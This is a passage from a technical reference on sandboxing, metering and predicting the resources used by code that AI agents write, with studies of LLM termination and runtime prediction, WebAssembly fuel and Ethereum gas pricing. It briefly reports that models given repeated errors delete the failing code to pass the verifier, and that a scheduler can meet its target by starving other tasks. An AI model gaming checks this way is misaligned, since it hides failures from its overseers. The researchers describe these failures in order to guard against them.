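*Kgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that writes eBPF programs from requests in English. GPT-4 writes a program, and another model call adds conditions that the program should satisfy, such as a port number being in the right byte order. A separate tool then checks these conditions for whole classes of inputs at once. If they hold, the program goes to the kernel's verifier. Error messages from either check go back into the prompt, and the system makes three attempts by default.

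The researchers tested Kgent on 40 requests and inspected the results by hand. The table shows the percentage of requests with each outcome.

| Method | Correct program | Accepted but wrong | No accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples | 30 | 2.5 | 67.5 |
| With error messages fed back | 60 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| With the added conditions as well | 77.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Full system, with more examples | 80 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

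Feedback from rejections doubled the success rate. It also seems to have tripled the share of programs that passed but were wrong, though only from one to three out of 40 requests. This would not be surprising, because the verifier's messages help a model write a safe program but don't describe what the user wanted. Slides from the researchers' talk, *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent* (2024), show a program that passed the compiler and the verifier but ignored IPv6, the newer type of internet address.

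GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, but Zheng, Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they gave models 75 rejected programs to repair. With the verifier's raw log and one attempt, Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) repaired 22 and GLM 5.2 repaired 28. Both repaired 38 with bpfix, a tool that uses the log to work out where the program lost the property that the verifier needed. With the raw log, most of the failed repairs passed the verifier but then failed tests of what the programs did (31 for Qwen and 36 for GLM). The verifier rejected 19 of Qwen's programs and 10 of GLM's.

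### Schedulers written by agents

Some recent systems let models write a larger piece of the kernel, the scheduler, which decides which program runs on which processor and when. Since version 6.12, Linux can load a scheduler as an eBPF program. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a very simple scheduler from an empty folder. One of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and 221 model calls, and cost $6. The scheduler it produced was slower than Linux's standard one on some tasks.

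They then built SchedCP, which gives an agent a library of existing schedulers and tools for measuring performance. An agent using it produced a scheduler in 2.5 minutes for $0.45. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison includes only one successful run without SchedCP, and the tasks were different.

SchedCP uses other checks alongside the eBPF verifier, because a scheduler can finish each decision promptly and still never choose a particular program, which then waits forever. The system analyses the code for this kind of unfairness, tests it in a small virtual machine and monitors its performance after deployment. If performance gets worse, it restores the old scheduler.

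By November 2026 models could do this much more reliably. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to generate schedulers for 120 combinations of machine, main task and background load. All the final schedulers loaded and ran without manual changes to their code. On average they improved the main task's performance by 26.5 per cent over the standard scheduler, though each was designed for one situation and the standard scheduler has to handle them all.

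In a selection of cases, 12 of the 69 rounds ended in a compiler or verifier error, 33 produced a working scheduler that missed its performance target, and 24 met the target. Much of the success came from the structure around the model. People had written a fixed 670-line framework, and the model received a database of 58 kernel functions with their exact forms.

After repeated errors, MorphSched returns to an earlier version of the program and gives the model a list of failures to avoid. The researchers added this step because they noticed that a model that keeps receiving errors tends to pile up unnecessary checks or delete the part of the program that caused the error. MorphSched also accepts a scheduler only if background work keeps a set share of its normal speed, because the easiest way to meet a performance target for one task is to starve the others.

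If a scheduler stalls the machine's tasks, the kernel can remove it while it is running. This enforced limit covers a failure that the verifier's proof does not. The researchers still recommend stronger analysis and longer tests before anyone uses these schedulers in production.

### Deriving a bound for ordinary programs

The eBPF verifier checks whether a program stays under a fixed limit. For programs in ordinary languages, a formula that gives resource use for any input size would be more useful. Automatic amortized resource analysis can derive such formulas. *A Reusable Machine-Calculus for Automated Resource Analyses* (2023) describes the method as adding information about resource use to a language's type system, the rules that classify values as numbers, lists and so on.

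The potential method assigns credits to each element of the input and subtracts one credit for each step the program takes. If the total can never fall below zero, the starting number of credits is an upper bound on the number of steps.

A function can join two lists by copying the first, element by element, in front of the second. Each copy uses one credit. If each element of the result needs *p* credits for later work, then each element of the first list must start with at least 1 + *p* credits, and each element of the second with at least *p*.

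Now suppose a program joins *x* and *y*, and then joins the result to *z*. We can work backwards:

1. Nothing happens after the second join, so its result needs no credits.
2. The second join copies the combined list of *x* and *y*, so each element of that list needs 1 credit.
3. For the first join, *p* is therefore 1. Each element of *x* needs 2 credits and each element of *y* needs 1.
4. The elements of *z* are never copied and need none.

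The program's total resource use is at most 2|*x*| + |*y*|, where |*x*| is the length of *x*. This bound is exact because the program copies *x* twice and *y* once. An analyser derives such a bound automatically. It gives each list an unknown number of credits, collects the inequalities that the code requires, and passes them to a standard linear programming solver.

Later versions can also derive nonlinear bounds. If we write the first record-matching script as a function on lists, each record needs one credit for every record after it, which adds up to the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons we counted by hand earlier. An operator who got that figure from an analyser could reject the script before running it.

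*Exponential Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) extends the method to exponential bounds, and *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) extends it to programs that interrupt their normal course when an error occurs. *Dependently-Typed AARA* (2026) deals with functions that take other functions as inputs. There are also versions for OCaml and Rust, which programmers use for real software. No version of the method can find a bound for every program, and a bound in steps has to be converted into seconds for a particular machine.

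Little or no published work seems to apply this method to code written by language models. The closest work is from 2019, when Tristan Knoth and colleagues used the method in a program generator without a language model. The generator searched for code that matched a description of the result and stayed within a resource limit.

An agent could use the method much as MorphSched uses the eBPF verifier, rewriting a function until the analyser finds an acceptable bound. The main obstacle is that agents mostly write Python. A Python variable can hold any type of value, and much of the work happens inside libraries, so somebody would have to supply a trustworthy figure for the resource use of each library function. Agents could write the most resource-intensive parts in OCaml or Rust instead, but the system would still have to count resource use during the run and enforce a limit on any code the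 analyser could not handle.

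## Predicting termination, memory and time from source code: three experiments

Methods for proving resource bounds work best on restricted code, but agents mostly write ordinary Python. A language model can read a program in almost any language and estimate whether it will finish and how much time and memory it will use. Researchers have tested these estimates on C programs from a verification competition, tests from real Python projects and solutions to programming contests.

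### Termination in 2,328 C programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the termination problems from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies programs. The models had to determine whether each of 2,328 C programs finishes on every possible input. About two-thirds of the programs do.

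A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". An answer of "terminates" needed no proof, but a model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, a small graph showing how the program enters a loop and never leaves it. For example, a program might read a whole number *x* and add 2 to it while *x* is even. The witness shows the program entering the loop with an even *x*, and adding 2 keeps *x* even, so the loop never ends. A verification tool, UAutomizer, checked whether the C program could follow the path in each witness.

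The competition's scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to a program terminating. If it answers "terminates", its expected score is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), or 34*p* − 32. "Unknown" scores zero, so "terminates" is the better answer only if *p* is above 32/34, about 94 per cent. At 90 per cent, answering "terminates" would lose 1.4 points on average, so the model should answer "unknown".

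These penalties suit a setting in which nothing else would stop an endless loop. If the operator also enforces a 90-second limit, a wrong prediction of "terminates" wastes at most 90 seconds of computing, so the operator can reasonably run a program with much less confidence that it will terminate.

### One answer or ten

GPT-5 did best, with F1 scores of 0.98 on the programs that terminate and 0.97 on those that do not. For each kind of program, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that kind that are correct with the share of programs of that kind that it identifies. A perfect score is 1.

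Under the competition's rules, one wrong "terminates" cancels sixteen correct ones, so even a few errors lower a score sharply. Sultan and colleagues therefore tried a more cautious method. They collected twenty answers per program from each model and drew ten at random. They ignored any "unknown" answers among the ten and accepted a verdict only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown". The table shows the scores, out of a possible 4,079.

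| Model | One answer | Ten answers | Programs without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

PROTON, the best verification tool in the competition, scored 3,685, and UAutomizer came second with 3,334. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would both have finished between these two tools. Both models date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

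Asking a model ten times identifies answers that it should withhold, but adds no information about the program. The weaker models gained most because they had more wrong answers to withhold. Qwen3-32B's F1 score on non-terminating programs nevertheless fell from 0.78 to 0.59, because F1 counts "unknown" as a mistake. The method also cannot catch an error that a model makes all ten times.

Ten answers also cost ten times as much as one. GPT-5's prompts averaged about 9,300 tokens, so at the prices used earlier, the input for ten answers about one program costs up to 12 cents, and the model's reasoning adds to that. Running a short script under a time limit would usually be cheaper.

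A high F1 score can also overstate how well the model would do in practice. A third of the competition's programs can run for ever, but the share is probably far lower among scripts that agents write. Suppose GPT-5 finds 97 per cent of non-terminating programs and 97 per cent of its warnings are right, which would give its F1 score of 0.97. It would then wrongly flag about 1.6 per cent of the competition's terminating programs. Among 10,000 agent scripts, of which 100 can run for ever, the same rates would produce 97 correct warnings and about 156 false ones.

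The competition's programs are public, so the models may have seen them during training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming the functions and variables in a related set of programs did not make the models less accurate.

### Long programs and missing proofs

All the models scored lower on longer programs. Programs that GPT-5 correctly labelled as terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly labelled as terminating averaged about 13,500. Length may not be the cause, because GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multi-threaded programs. It failed on about 15 per cent of those, but almost never on simple loops, arrays and recursion. Agents' throwaway scripts are usually short and single-threaded, which should make them easier to predict, but much of their computation happens in libraries whose code may not be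 given to the model.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. Only 41.4 per cent of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers came with a valid witness, as did 40.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its failed witnesses had the wrong content. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers checked witnesses only with UAutomizer, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does.

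This also changes when GPT-5 should answer at all. If its witness were certain to pass, GPT-5 should answer "does not terminate" when its confidence is above the same 94 per cent. If only 41 per cent of the witnesses pass, the threshold rises to about 97.5 per cent, because the expected reward is smaller and the penalty is still 16 points.

The competition's format for witnesses is part of the problem. Sultan and colleagues tried a simpler one on 40 short programs, asking models to state the inputs on which the program runs for ever, such as "*x* is negative and *y* is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87 per cent of the time, whereas it produced valid graphs for the same programs 80 per cent of the time. On 40 harder programs, with products and squares in their conditions, it was right 77 per cent of the time. The researchers checked these answers against conditions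 worked out by hand. A new program would have no such condition to check against, and someone would still have to prove that the stated inputs cause an endless loop.

For an operator, the lack of a proof matters more when the answer is "terminates", because they would run the program based on that answer. A model can help by proposing a proof for other software to check. Sultan and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models suggested ranking functions. A ranking function is a whole-number quantity that falls with every repetition of a loop and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end. In the record-matching script from the start of this reference, the number of pairs still to compare is a ranking function. Once a checker has confirmed that a suggested quantity always falls, the model's reliability no longer matters.

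### Time and memory in real projects

To set a limit on time or memory, an operator needs an estimate of how much the code will use. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked twelve models to predict a test's running time and peak memory use. Their 435 examples came from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of bugs in Python projects that Bai and colleagues used to measure token use. Bogomolov and Zharov ran the tests before and after the bug was fixed and recorded the results.

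Each model gave a single answer without running anything. Its input included up to 500,000 characters of the project's code. The researchers selected this code using the record of the actual run, so it contained every function the test used. Someone forecasting a new run would have no such record and would probably do worse with the same models.

Time and memory varied by several orders of magnitude, so Bogomolov and Zharov measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where a prediction ten times too high or too low has an error of 1. GPT-5.4 had the smallest average errors, 0.567 for memory and 0.578 for time, which means its typical predictions were off by factors of about 3.7 and 3.8. For a test that needs 100 megabytes, a typical prediction would be about 27 or 370 megabytes.

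The other models did worse. Claude Opus 4.7's typical error was a factor of about 7 for memory and 15 for time. CWM, which Meta had trained on records of running programs, was off by a factor of 65 on time, largely because it predicted zero milliseconds in 247 cases. Qwen3-30B came third on memory, although its predictions barely rose as actual memory use rose. A model can therefore get a fairly good average error without distinguishing programs that use little memory from those that use a lot.

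The models were also poor at predicting which functions would take longest. Each had to list its predictions, and even the best model, GPT-5.5, put the function that actually took longest among its first five in only 17 per cent of cases. About 70 per cent of the functions that GPT-5.4 listed did not appear in the record of the run.

Bogomolov and Zharov report anecdotally that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised their experiments, always predicted that a run would take around 20 minutes, whether it took seven minutes or two hours.

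An agent with a sandbox can do better by running its script on a small part of the data and scaling up the measured time, as the engineer did with 1,000 customer records. It still has to judge correctly how the time grows with the amount of data.

### From a prediction to a time limit

The average error does not show whether a model's predictions are too high or too low. This matters when setting a limit, because a limit that is too low stops programs that were working properly, while one that is too high wastes resources only when a program misbehaves.

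The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's predictions on the logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4's time predictions, with both times in milliseconds, the line is

log₁₀(predicted) = 0.8 × log₁₀(actual) + 0.5

A test that takes 10 milliseconds has a logarithm of 1, so the line gives 1.3, or about 20 milliseconds. The predicted and actual times are equal where 0.2 × log₁₀(actual) = 0.5, which is a logarithm of 2.5, or 316 milliseconds. GPT-5.4 therefore tends to overestimate the time of tests that take less than about a third of a second and to underestimate the time of longer ones. The table gives more values, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. These values are calculated from the fitted lines, not measured, and may be less reliable for the longest runs if few tests took that long.

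| Actual time | GPT-5.4's line | GPT-5.5's line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 126 milliseconds | 277 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 32 seconds | 134 seconds |

If an operator used GPT-5.4's prediction as the time limit, a typical ten-second run would be stopped halfway. A limit of twice the prediction would barely cover that run and would still cut off the 100-second run. A limit of ten times the prediction would cover every row of the table, but individual predictions are scattered around the line, so some limits would still be too low.

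GPT-5.5 had a larger average error on time, a factor of nearly five, but it would be the safer choice for setting limits because its prediction line stays above the actual time for runs of up to about 27 minutes. Some overestimation is desirable in a limit. Bogomolov and Zharov describe it as a weakness that makes the models less useful for predicting load, which is true for somebody planning how many machines to buy.

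The lines give the typical prediction for a known running time, but an operator has the prediction and wants the running time. Because the points are scattered, reading a line backwards gives the wrong answer. It would be better to collect predictions and actual times from one's own agents and regress the actual times on the predictions.

### A predictor trained on past runs

General-purpose models get little training on this task. In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2026, first released in September 2025), Akhauri, Song and colleagues trained a small, 300-million-parameter model only to predict numbers from code. The model takes a program as text and outputs its prediction as a sign, an exponent and separate digits. For example, it writes 72.5 as a plus sign, the exponent −1 and the digits 7, 2 and 5, which stand for 725 × 10⁻¹. This format lets a single model predict both very small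 and very large values. The final prediction is the median of 64 attempts.

Part of the training data came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with Python solutions. The researchers ran about 99,000 solutions and measured the peak memory of each. On solutions the model had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the measured values. In one example, two solutions to the same problem used 5,464 and 9,672 bytes, and the model predicted 5,488 and 10,489.5.

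GPT-5 did worse on the same task, even with about 50 solved examples in its prompt. Each prediction with that prompt cost about 31 cents. Renting a graphics processor for an hour costs roughly the same, and the small model can make 45,000 predictions in that time.

### Why a good ranking can hide poor estimates

The rank correlation that Akhauri and colleagues report is Spearman's. It sorts the programs once by predicted memory and once by actual memory, and compares their positions. If *d* is the difference between a program's two positions and there are *n* programs without ties, the correlation is

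ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If every prediction were one hundredth of the true value, the correlation would still be 1, but a memory limit based on the predictions would stop every program.

A high correlation can also come from easy comparisons. For example, a test set could have ten contest problems with ten solutions each, where every solution to one problem needs more memory than any solution to the problem before it. A predictor might identify which problem each program solves and rank the problems correctly, but put the ten solutions to each problem in random order. The average *d*² would then be 16.5, and the correlation over all 100 programs would be 1 − 6 × 1,650 / 999,900, or 0.99, even though the predictor would be useless for choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

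Something similar happened with APPS, though less extremely. When Akhauri and colleagues looked only at problems with more than eight solutions and ranked the solutions to each problem separately, the correlation was typically about 0.54. They point out that the solutions to some problems use almost the same amount of memory, which makes them hard to rank. The model was still much better than chance at finding the solution that used the least memory.

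The data also leave out much of what an operator worries about. Each run had to finish within ten seconds. The measurement covered only memory that Python itself manages, so it missed much of what numerical libraries such as NumPy, which agents routinely use, allocate. For other languages the researchers used a different collection, which did not include the programs' inputs, and the correlation ranged from 0.75 for C++ to 0.35 for PHP.

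If an agent uses a predictor to choose which program to run, the predictor's errors on the chosen programs will be worse than its average error in tests. For example, an agent that writes ten scripts and runs the one with the lowest predicted memory will tend to pick one whose memory use the predictor has underestimated.

### Setting a limit from a range

A single number gives no indication of how wrong it might be. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give a realistic range as well. In May 2026 they proposed scoring a whole set of predictions for the same program together. If the model makes *K* predictions *p*₁, …, *p*_*K* and the true value is *y*, the set's score is

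−(average distance from each *p* to *y*) + ½ × (average distance between two predictions)

The second average runs over all *K*² pairs, including each prediction paired with itself. The first term rewards predictions near the truth, and the second keeps them from all converging on one value. Each prediction's reward is how much the set's score would fall without it.

Suppose the true value is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8. The whole set scores −0.89. Without the 8 it would score −1.25, so the 8 adds 0.36. The 4 also adds 0.36, but the 3 adds only 0.11. Although the 8 is furthest from the true value, it is useful because it is the only prediction above 5.

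On APPS, the method raised the rank correlation to 0.96, from 0.93 with ordinary training. The average error hardly changed, falling from 29,500 to 29,100 bytes. This error is about three times the memory used by the larger of the two example programs above, so a few large programs probably account for most of it. An error of 29,000 bytes is negligible in a container with 5 GiB of memory. An operator needs to know whether the predictor can detect the rare script that will use several gigabytes, and neither the rank correlation nor the average error measures this.

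An operator can turn a predicted range into a limit by choosing a high quantile. If the predicted distribution is accurate, a limit at the 99th percentile, for example, stops 1 per cent of normal runs. The operator can raise or lower the limit depending on how much harm stopping a run does.

The size of the errors determines how high this limit has to be. Suppose GPT-5.4's errors on memory in Bogomolov and Zharov's experiment follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, centred on zero. With an average error of 0.567, the limit would have to be about 8 times the prediction for 90 per cent of runs to stay under it, and about 45 times for 99 per cent. For a script predicted to use 100 megabytes, the 99 per cent limit is 4.5 gigabytes, which is most of the container's memory. With errors this large, using the prediction is hardly better than giving every script the same fixed limit.

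Park and colleagues' ranges were fairly accurate after an adjustment that widens or narrows them to match known results. On average across five datasets, two of them about code, the share of true values inside the 90 per cent range was within 3 percentage points of 90. The unadjusted predictions would be a dangerous basis for a limit, because on APPS their standard deviation was only about 300 bytes, roughly a hundredth of the average error.

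The worst cases are also the hardest to predict. In a test on the running time of programs for graphics processors, Park and colleagues' model predicted most cases better than a model with ordinary training, but its predicted ranges scored worse overall because they were far off in a few difficult cases. They scored slightly better only when the researchers left out the worst 2 per cent of cases, and a limit at the 99th percentile depends on those cases.

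The ranges' accuracy also applies to many runs taken together. If 1 per cent of runs exceed their limits, the predictor is working as intended, but nobody knows in advance which runs these will be. As with TokenCast, the operator should expect more misses on unfamiliar problems, and the enforced limit keeps a miss from using too many resources.

### Must a checker that never errs leave cases unanswered?

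Stronger models will make fewer of these errors, and one might hope for a model that makes none. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that such a system would have to leave some questions unanswered that people can answer. The conclusion depends on how they define three terms:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may always answer "don't know". Some of their proofs use the word "safe" for this.
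- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

One proof shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Its simplest version concerns a system A that always finishes and decides whether programs terminate.

1. As in the halting argument, write a program G that asks A about G and does the opposite. If A answers "terminates", G loops for ever, and otherwise G stops.
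2. An accurate A therefore never answers "terminates", so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G terminates.
3. A cannot give that answer, so there is a problem that people can solve and A cannot.

The halting argument shows that an accurate checker must give no answer for some program. Panigrahy and Sharan add that people who trust the checker to be accurate know the answer for that program.

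Abstaining on G keeps A accurate, but the definition of accuracy already allows for this, so it does not refute the theorem. A system that abstains on G does not have human-level reasoning as defined. The theorem still allows for a checker that is safe to rely on. An operator who gets "don't know" can run G under a time limit, and G will stop as soon as A has answered.

The comparison with people is also less unfavourable to the machine than it sounds, because Panigrahy and Sharan's definition tests A, but not people, on a program built to defeat whoever is being tested. One could write a program that shows its own text to a particular engineer, waits for her verdict, loops for ever if she says that it terminates, and stops otherwise. Like A, she could never correctly say that it terminates, although colleagues who trusted her never to be wrong could work out that it does. Panigrahy and Sharan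 say they do not claim that people are superior to machines in general.

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof also assumes that A is accurate. If A sometimes makes mistakes, it might answer "terminates", and G would then run for ever. None of the models in Sultan and colleagues' experiment meets this condition, since even GPT-5 gave some wrong answers. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to be based on testing, but passing many tests does not prove that a system never errs, so a conclusion about G based on such trust is not guaranteed to be true.

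They also extend the result to systems that express their confidence as a probability. The system's probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts, unless the system always abstains. For any such system, some program halts at least 99 per cent of the time, yet the system has to abstain on it. The program runs the system on the program's own text many times, estimates how often it answers "halts", and does the opposite of the majority answer. The requirement applies to each program separately, whereas Park and colleagues measured how often their ranges were right over many programs. A predictor can therefore do well on their measure and still be badly wrong about a program like this one.

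The difficulty remains even with a time limit, for the same reason as in the time hierarchy theorem. For any number of steps *T*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within *T* steps. People who trust A can prove this briefly, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps itself. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) concludes that software that checks agents' programs before they run has to abstain on some programs or get some wrong if it is always faster than running the program in a sandbox.

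Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it. Such a program has to query the checker or contain a copy of it. A script in a container without network access could not query GPT-5, and a model of that size would not fit into 5 GiB of memory. Akhauri and colleagues' predictor, which has 300 million parameters, would fit easily. An operator who relies on a small checker should therefore make sure the agent cannot access its parameters.

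Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker can be useful without judging every program. It only needs to recognize a set of programs that includes every one the operator must allow and none the operator must refuse. For example, an operator could promise to run any script whose loops all have fixed limits and whose calculated resource use is below a set figure. Those scripts could start at once, while others could wait for human review or run in a stricter sandbox.

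## Counting instructions during the run: WebAssembly fuel

Whether a program finishes within a time limit depends partly on the computer. A script that normally takes 80 seconds may meet a 90-second limit on an idle machine and miss it on a busy one. An operator can instead count the instructions a program executes and stop it at a fixed number. Unlike the eBPF verifier, this method doesn't have to prove anything about the program before it starts.

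WebAssembly makes it practical to count instructions during a run. It is a compact format of simple instructions, first designed for web browsers, and compilers can produce it from Rust, C and other languages. A program called a runtime executes the instructions. The code can read and write only the memory that the runtime gives it. To reach anything else, such as a file or a website, it has to call a function supplied by the host, the software around the runtime.

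### How a program uses fuel

Wasmtime is an open-source WebAssembly runtime. An operator can give a program a number of units of fuel, and most instructions use one unit each. Consider a loop that counts down to zero:

1. Read the counter.
2. Load the number 1.
3. Subtract it from the counter.
4. Store the result and keep a copy.
5. If the copy is not zero, go back to step 1.

Each round of the loop uses five units of fuel. Starting from 1,000, the loop uses about 5,000 units and finishes. Starting from 3,000, it would need 15,000, so with a limit of 10,000 units it stops at about the 2,000th round. A faulty version that never reached zero would stop there too.

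The example in Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* gives a program 10,000 units of fuel to calculate a Fibonacci number by a slow recursive method, then refills the fuel and tries the next number until a run fails. Each number takes about 1.6 times as much work as the one before, so ten times as much fuel would get the program only about five numbers further.

When the fuel runs out, the runtime can end the program or pause it and return control to the host. After a pause, the host can add fuel and let the program continue from the same point, which avoids the lost work described at the start of this reference. But the host still has to decide whether to add more, and an endless loop will use up any amount.

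Fuel converts only roughly into time. At a billion instructions a second, 10 million units last a hundredth of a second. But an instruction that waits for data from main memory takes much longer than an addition, and a single WebAssembly instruction can copy megabytes. Some runtimes therefore deduct fuel for copying based on the number of bytes.

### Fuel or a timer

Wasmtime can also interrupt a program using a timer. The host increases a shared counter, called the epoch, at regular intervals, and the program stops or pauses when the epoch reaches a deadline. Wasmtime's second example uses this to stop a recursive calculation of the hundredth Fibonacci number after one second; the calculation would otherwise take tens of thousands of years at a billion calls a second.

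According to the same documentation, the timer slows programs by around 10 per cent and fuel slows them by a larger, unspecified amount. To reduce the work of counting, Wasmtime already adds up the fuel for several instructions and updates the counter only before an instruction with an outside effect, as the developer Alex Crichton recalled in a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2025), the organisation behind Wasmtime.

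A program given the same input and the same fuel stops at the same instruction every time, whereas with a timer it may stop early in one run and finish in the next. This repeatability helps an agent debug its own script, because a failure caused by the limit will happen again under the same conditions. The stopping point can still be unsafe, since a program that runs out of fuel between two file updates will leave the second one undone on every such run.

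Fuel alone does not make a run repeatable. A request for more memory may succeed on one machine and fail on another, which may change how the program behaves. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests allocating the maximum memory at the start, so that any failure happens before the program begins.

The timer is usually enough if an operator only wants to stop endless loops, and it has lower overhead. Neither method can interrupt a call to a host function, because both checks are in the WebAssembly code, so the host needs its own timeout for those calls.

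### Ceilings on memory and stack

A program can request a gigabyte of memory with a handful of instructions, so a fuel limit does little to restrict memory. Wasmtime lets the host approve or refuse each request for more memory. If the host refuses, the program receives an error value and can continue with the memory it has. According to Wasmtime's documentation, this control covers only what the WebAssembly program itself allocates, not the runtime's own records or anything the host allocates on the program's behalf.

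Such a limit can also allow more memory than its stated amount. IronClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs tools in Wasmtime, has a default memory limit of 10 MB. Version 0.22.0 applies this limit to each memory separately, and a WebAssembly program may have more than one memory. IronClaw allows up to ten, so a tool with ten memories could hold about 100 MB.

The stack needs a separate limit. It holds data for every unfinished function call, so a function that keeps calling itself can fill it long before the fuel runs out. If each call needs 100 bytes, a 1 MB stack has room for about 10,000 unfinished calls. Barbacane, a gateway that manages requests to web services, limits each call to a plugin to 1 MB of stack, 16 MB of memory and 100 milliseconds. It also gives the plugin an amount of fuel chosen to last roughly 100 milliseconds.

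### The permits of Telescript agents

The idea of charging a program for computation predates WebAssembly. In the 1990s the American company General Magic developed Telescript, a language for "mobile agents", which were ordinary programs, with no language model, that travelled between computers to do errands such as buying theatre tickets. The owner of a computer that received one was in much the same position as someone running generated code today.

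*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains that every agent carried a permit, which could set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes and a maximum amount of computation, called the allowance. An agent that tried to exceed any of these limits was destroyed. The mailing-list message *More crypto in real life…* (1994) calls the unit of the allowance the "teleclick", and *Info on Telescript* adds that a computer could charge a visiting agent, say, 30 teleclicks for access to a resource.

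The agent's owner, the place it visited and the wider region of the network could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. An agent could create other agents, but it had to share its allowance with them. Many current limits lack this rule, so a program can stay within its own limit and still use more resources by starting new programs.

In White's example, a shopping agent limited itself to 90 per cent of its remaining time and computation while it shopped. If it exceeded this temporary limit, it received a warning and still had the other 10 per cent to travel home and report. A modern agent's script could keep a similar reserve to save partial results.

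### Ethereum's gas and the attack of 2016

Ethereum is a network on which people publish and run programs called contracts. Many computers repeat each run and have to agree on the result. They could not do so if a timer limited the run, because a slow computer would stop a program that a fast one finished. Ethereum therefore assigns each instruction a number of units called gas. Whoever starts a run pays for its gas. The network processes transactions in batches called blocks, and each block has a gas limit.

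In September 2016 an attacker exploited an underpriced Ethereum instruction, EXTCODESIZE, which returns the size of another contract's code. At the time it cost only 20 units of gas, although it made each computer on the network read from its disk. Wilcke (2016), in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, reported that the attacker's transactions used it about 50,000 times per block. Those calls cost only a million units of gas per block.

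Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that such blocks took about 20 to 60 seconds to check and that the network produced new blocks two to three times more slowly. These figures imply roughly a millisecond for each disk read, long enough for a processor to execute a million simple instructions. Ethereum counted the gas correctly, but the amount of gas it charged bore little relation to the work done.

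Buterin first advised users to keep more data in fast memory and to vote for a gas limit about a third as large. These measures reduced the harm, but the lower limit also left less room for honest transactions. Swende (2016) wrote in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* that software patches had made the network more resilient but that the prices also had to change.

Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, set the new prices, aiming to keep the data that a computer had to read for one block to about 8 MB:

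| Operation | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Read the size of another contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| Read an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Call another contract | 40 | 700 |

The attacker's 50,000 calls would now use 35 million units, more than six times the 5.5 million limit Buterin recommended for a whole block.

Under the same proposal, a contract that calls another can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so after 44 nested calls at most about half the original gas remains. Buterin estimated that this would limit nesting to about 340 levels in practice, compared with a fixed limit of about 1,024 before.

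The new prices soon became too low. Ethereum's *EIP-1884* raised the charge for reading a stored value from 200 to 800 gas, because the network's data had grown and each read took more work. *EIP-2929* then raised the charges for such operations about threefold, citing researchers who had replayed the network's history and found that malicious transactions still took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average one.

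Another revision was in preparation in August 2026. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that it would again raise the price of creating and reading stored data. Developers replayed past transactions under the new prices and found that most would be unaffected, but some contracts would fail because they contain fixed amounts of gas. Ethereum's developers had also considered raising the prices of some computing instructions, but dropped the idea when new tests showed that faster software had made the increase unnecessary. Anyone who meters agents' code also has to keep the charges for each operation up to date, and a change can stop a script that used to finish.

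### Three products for code written by agents

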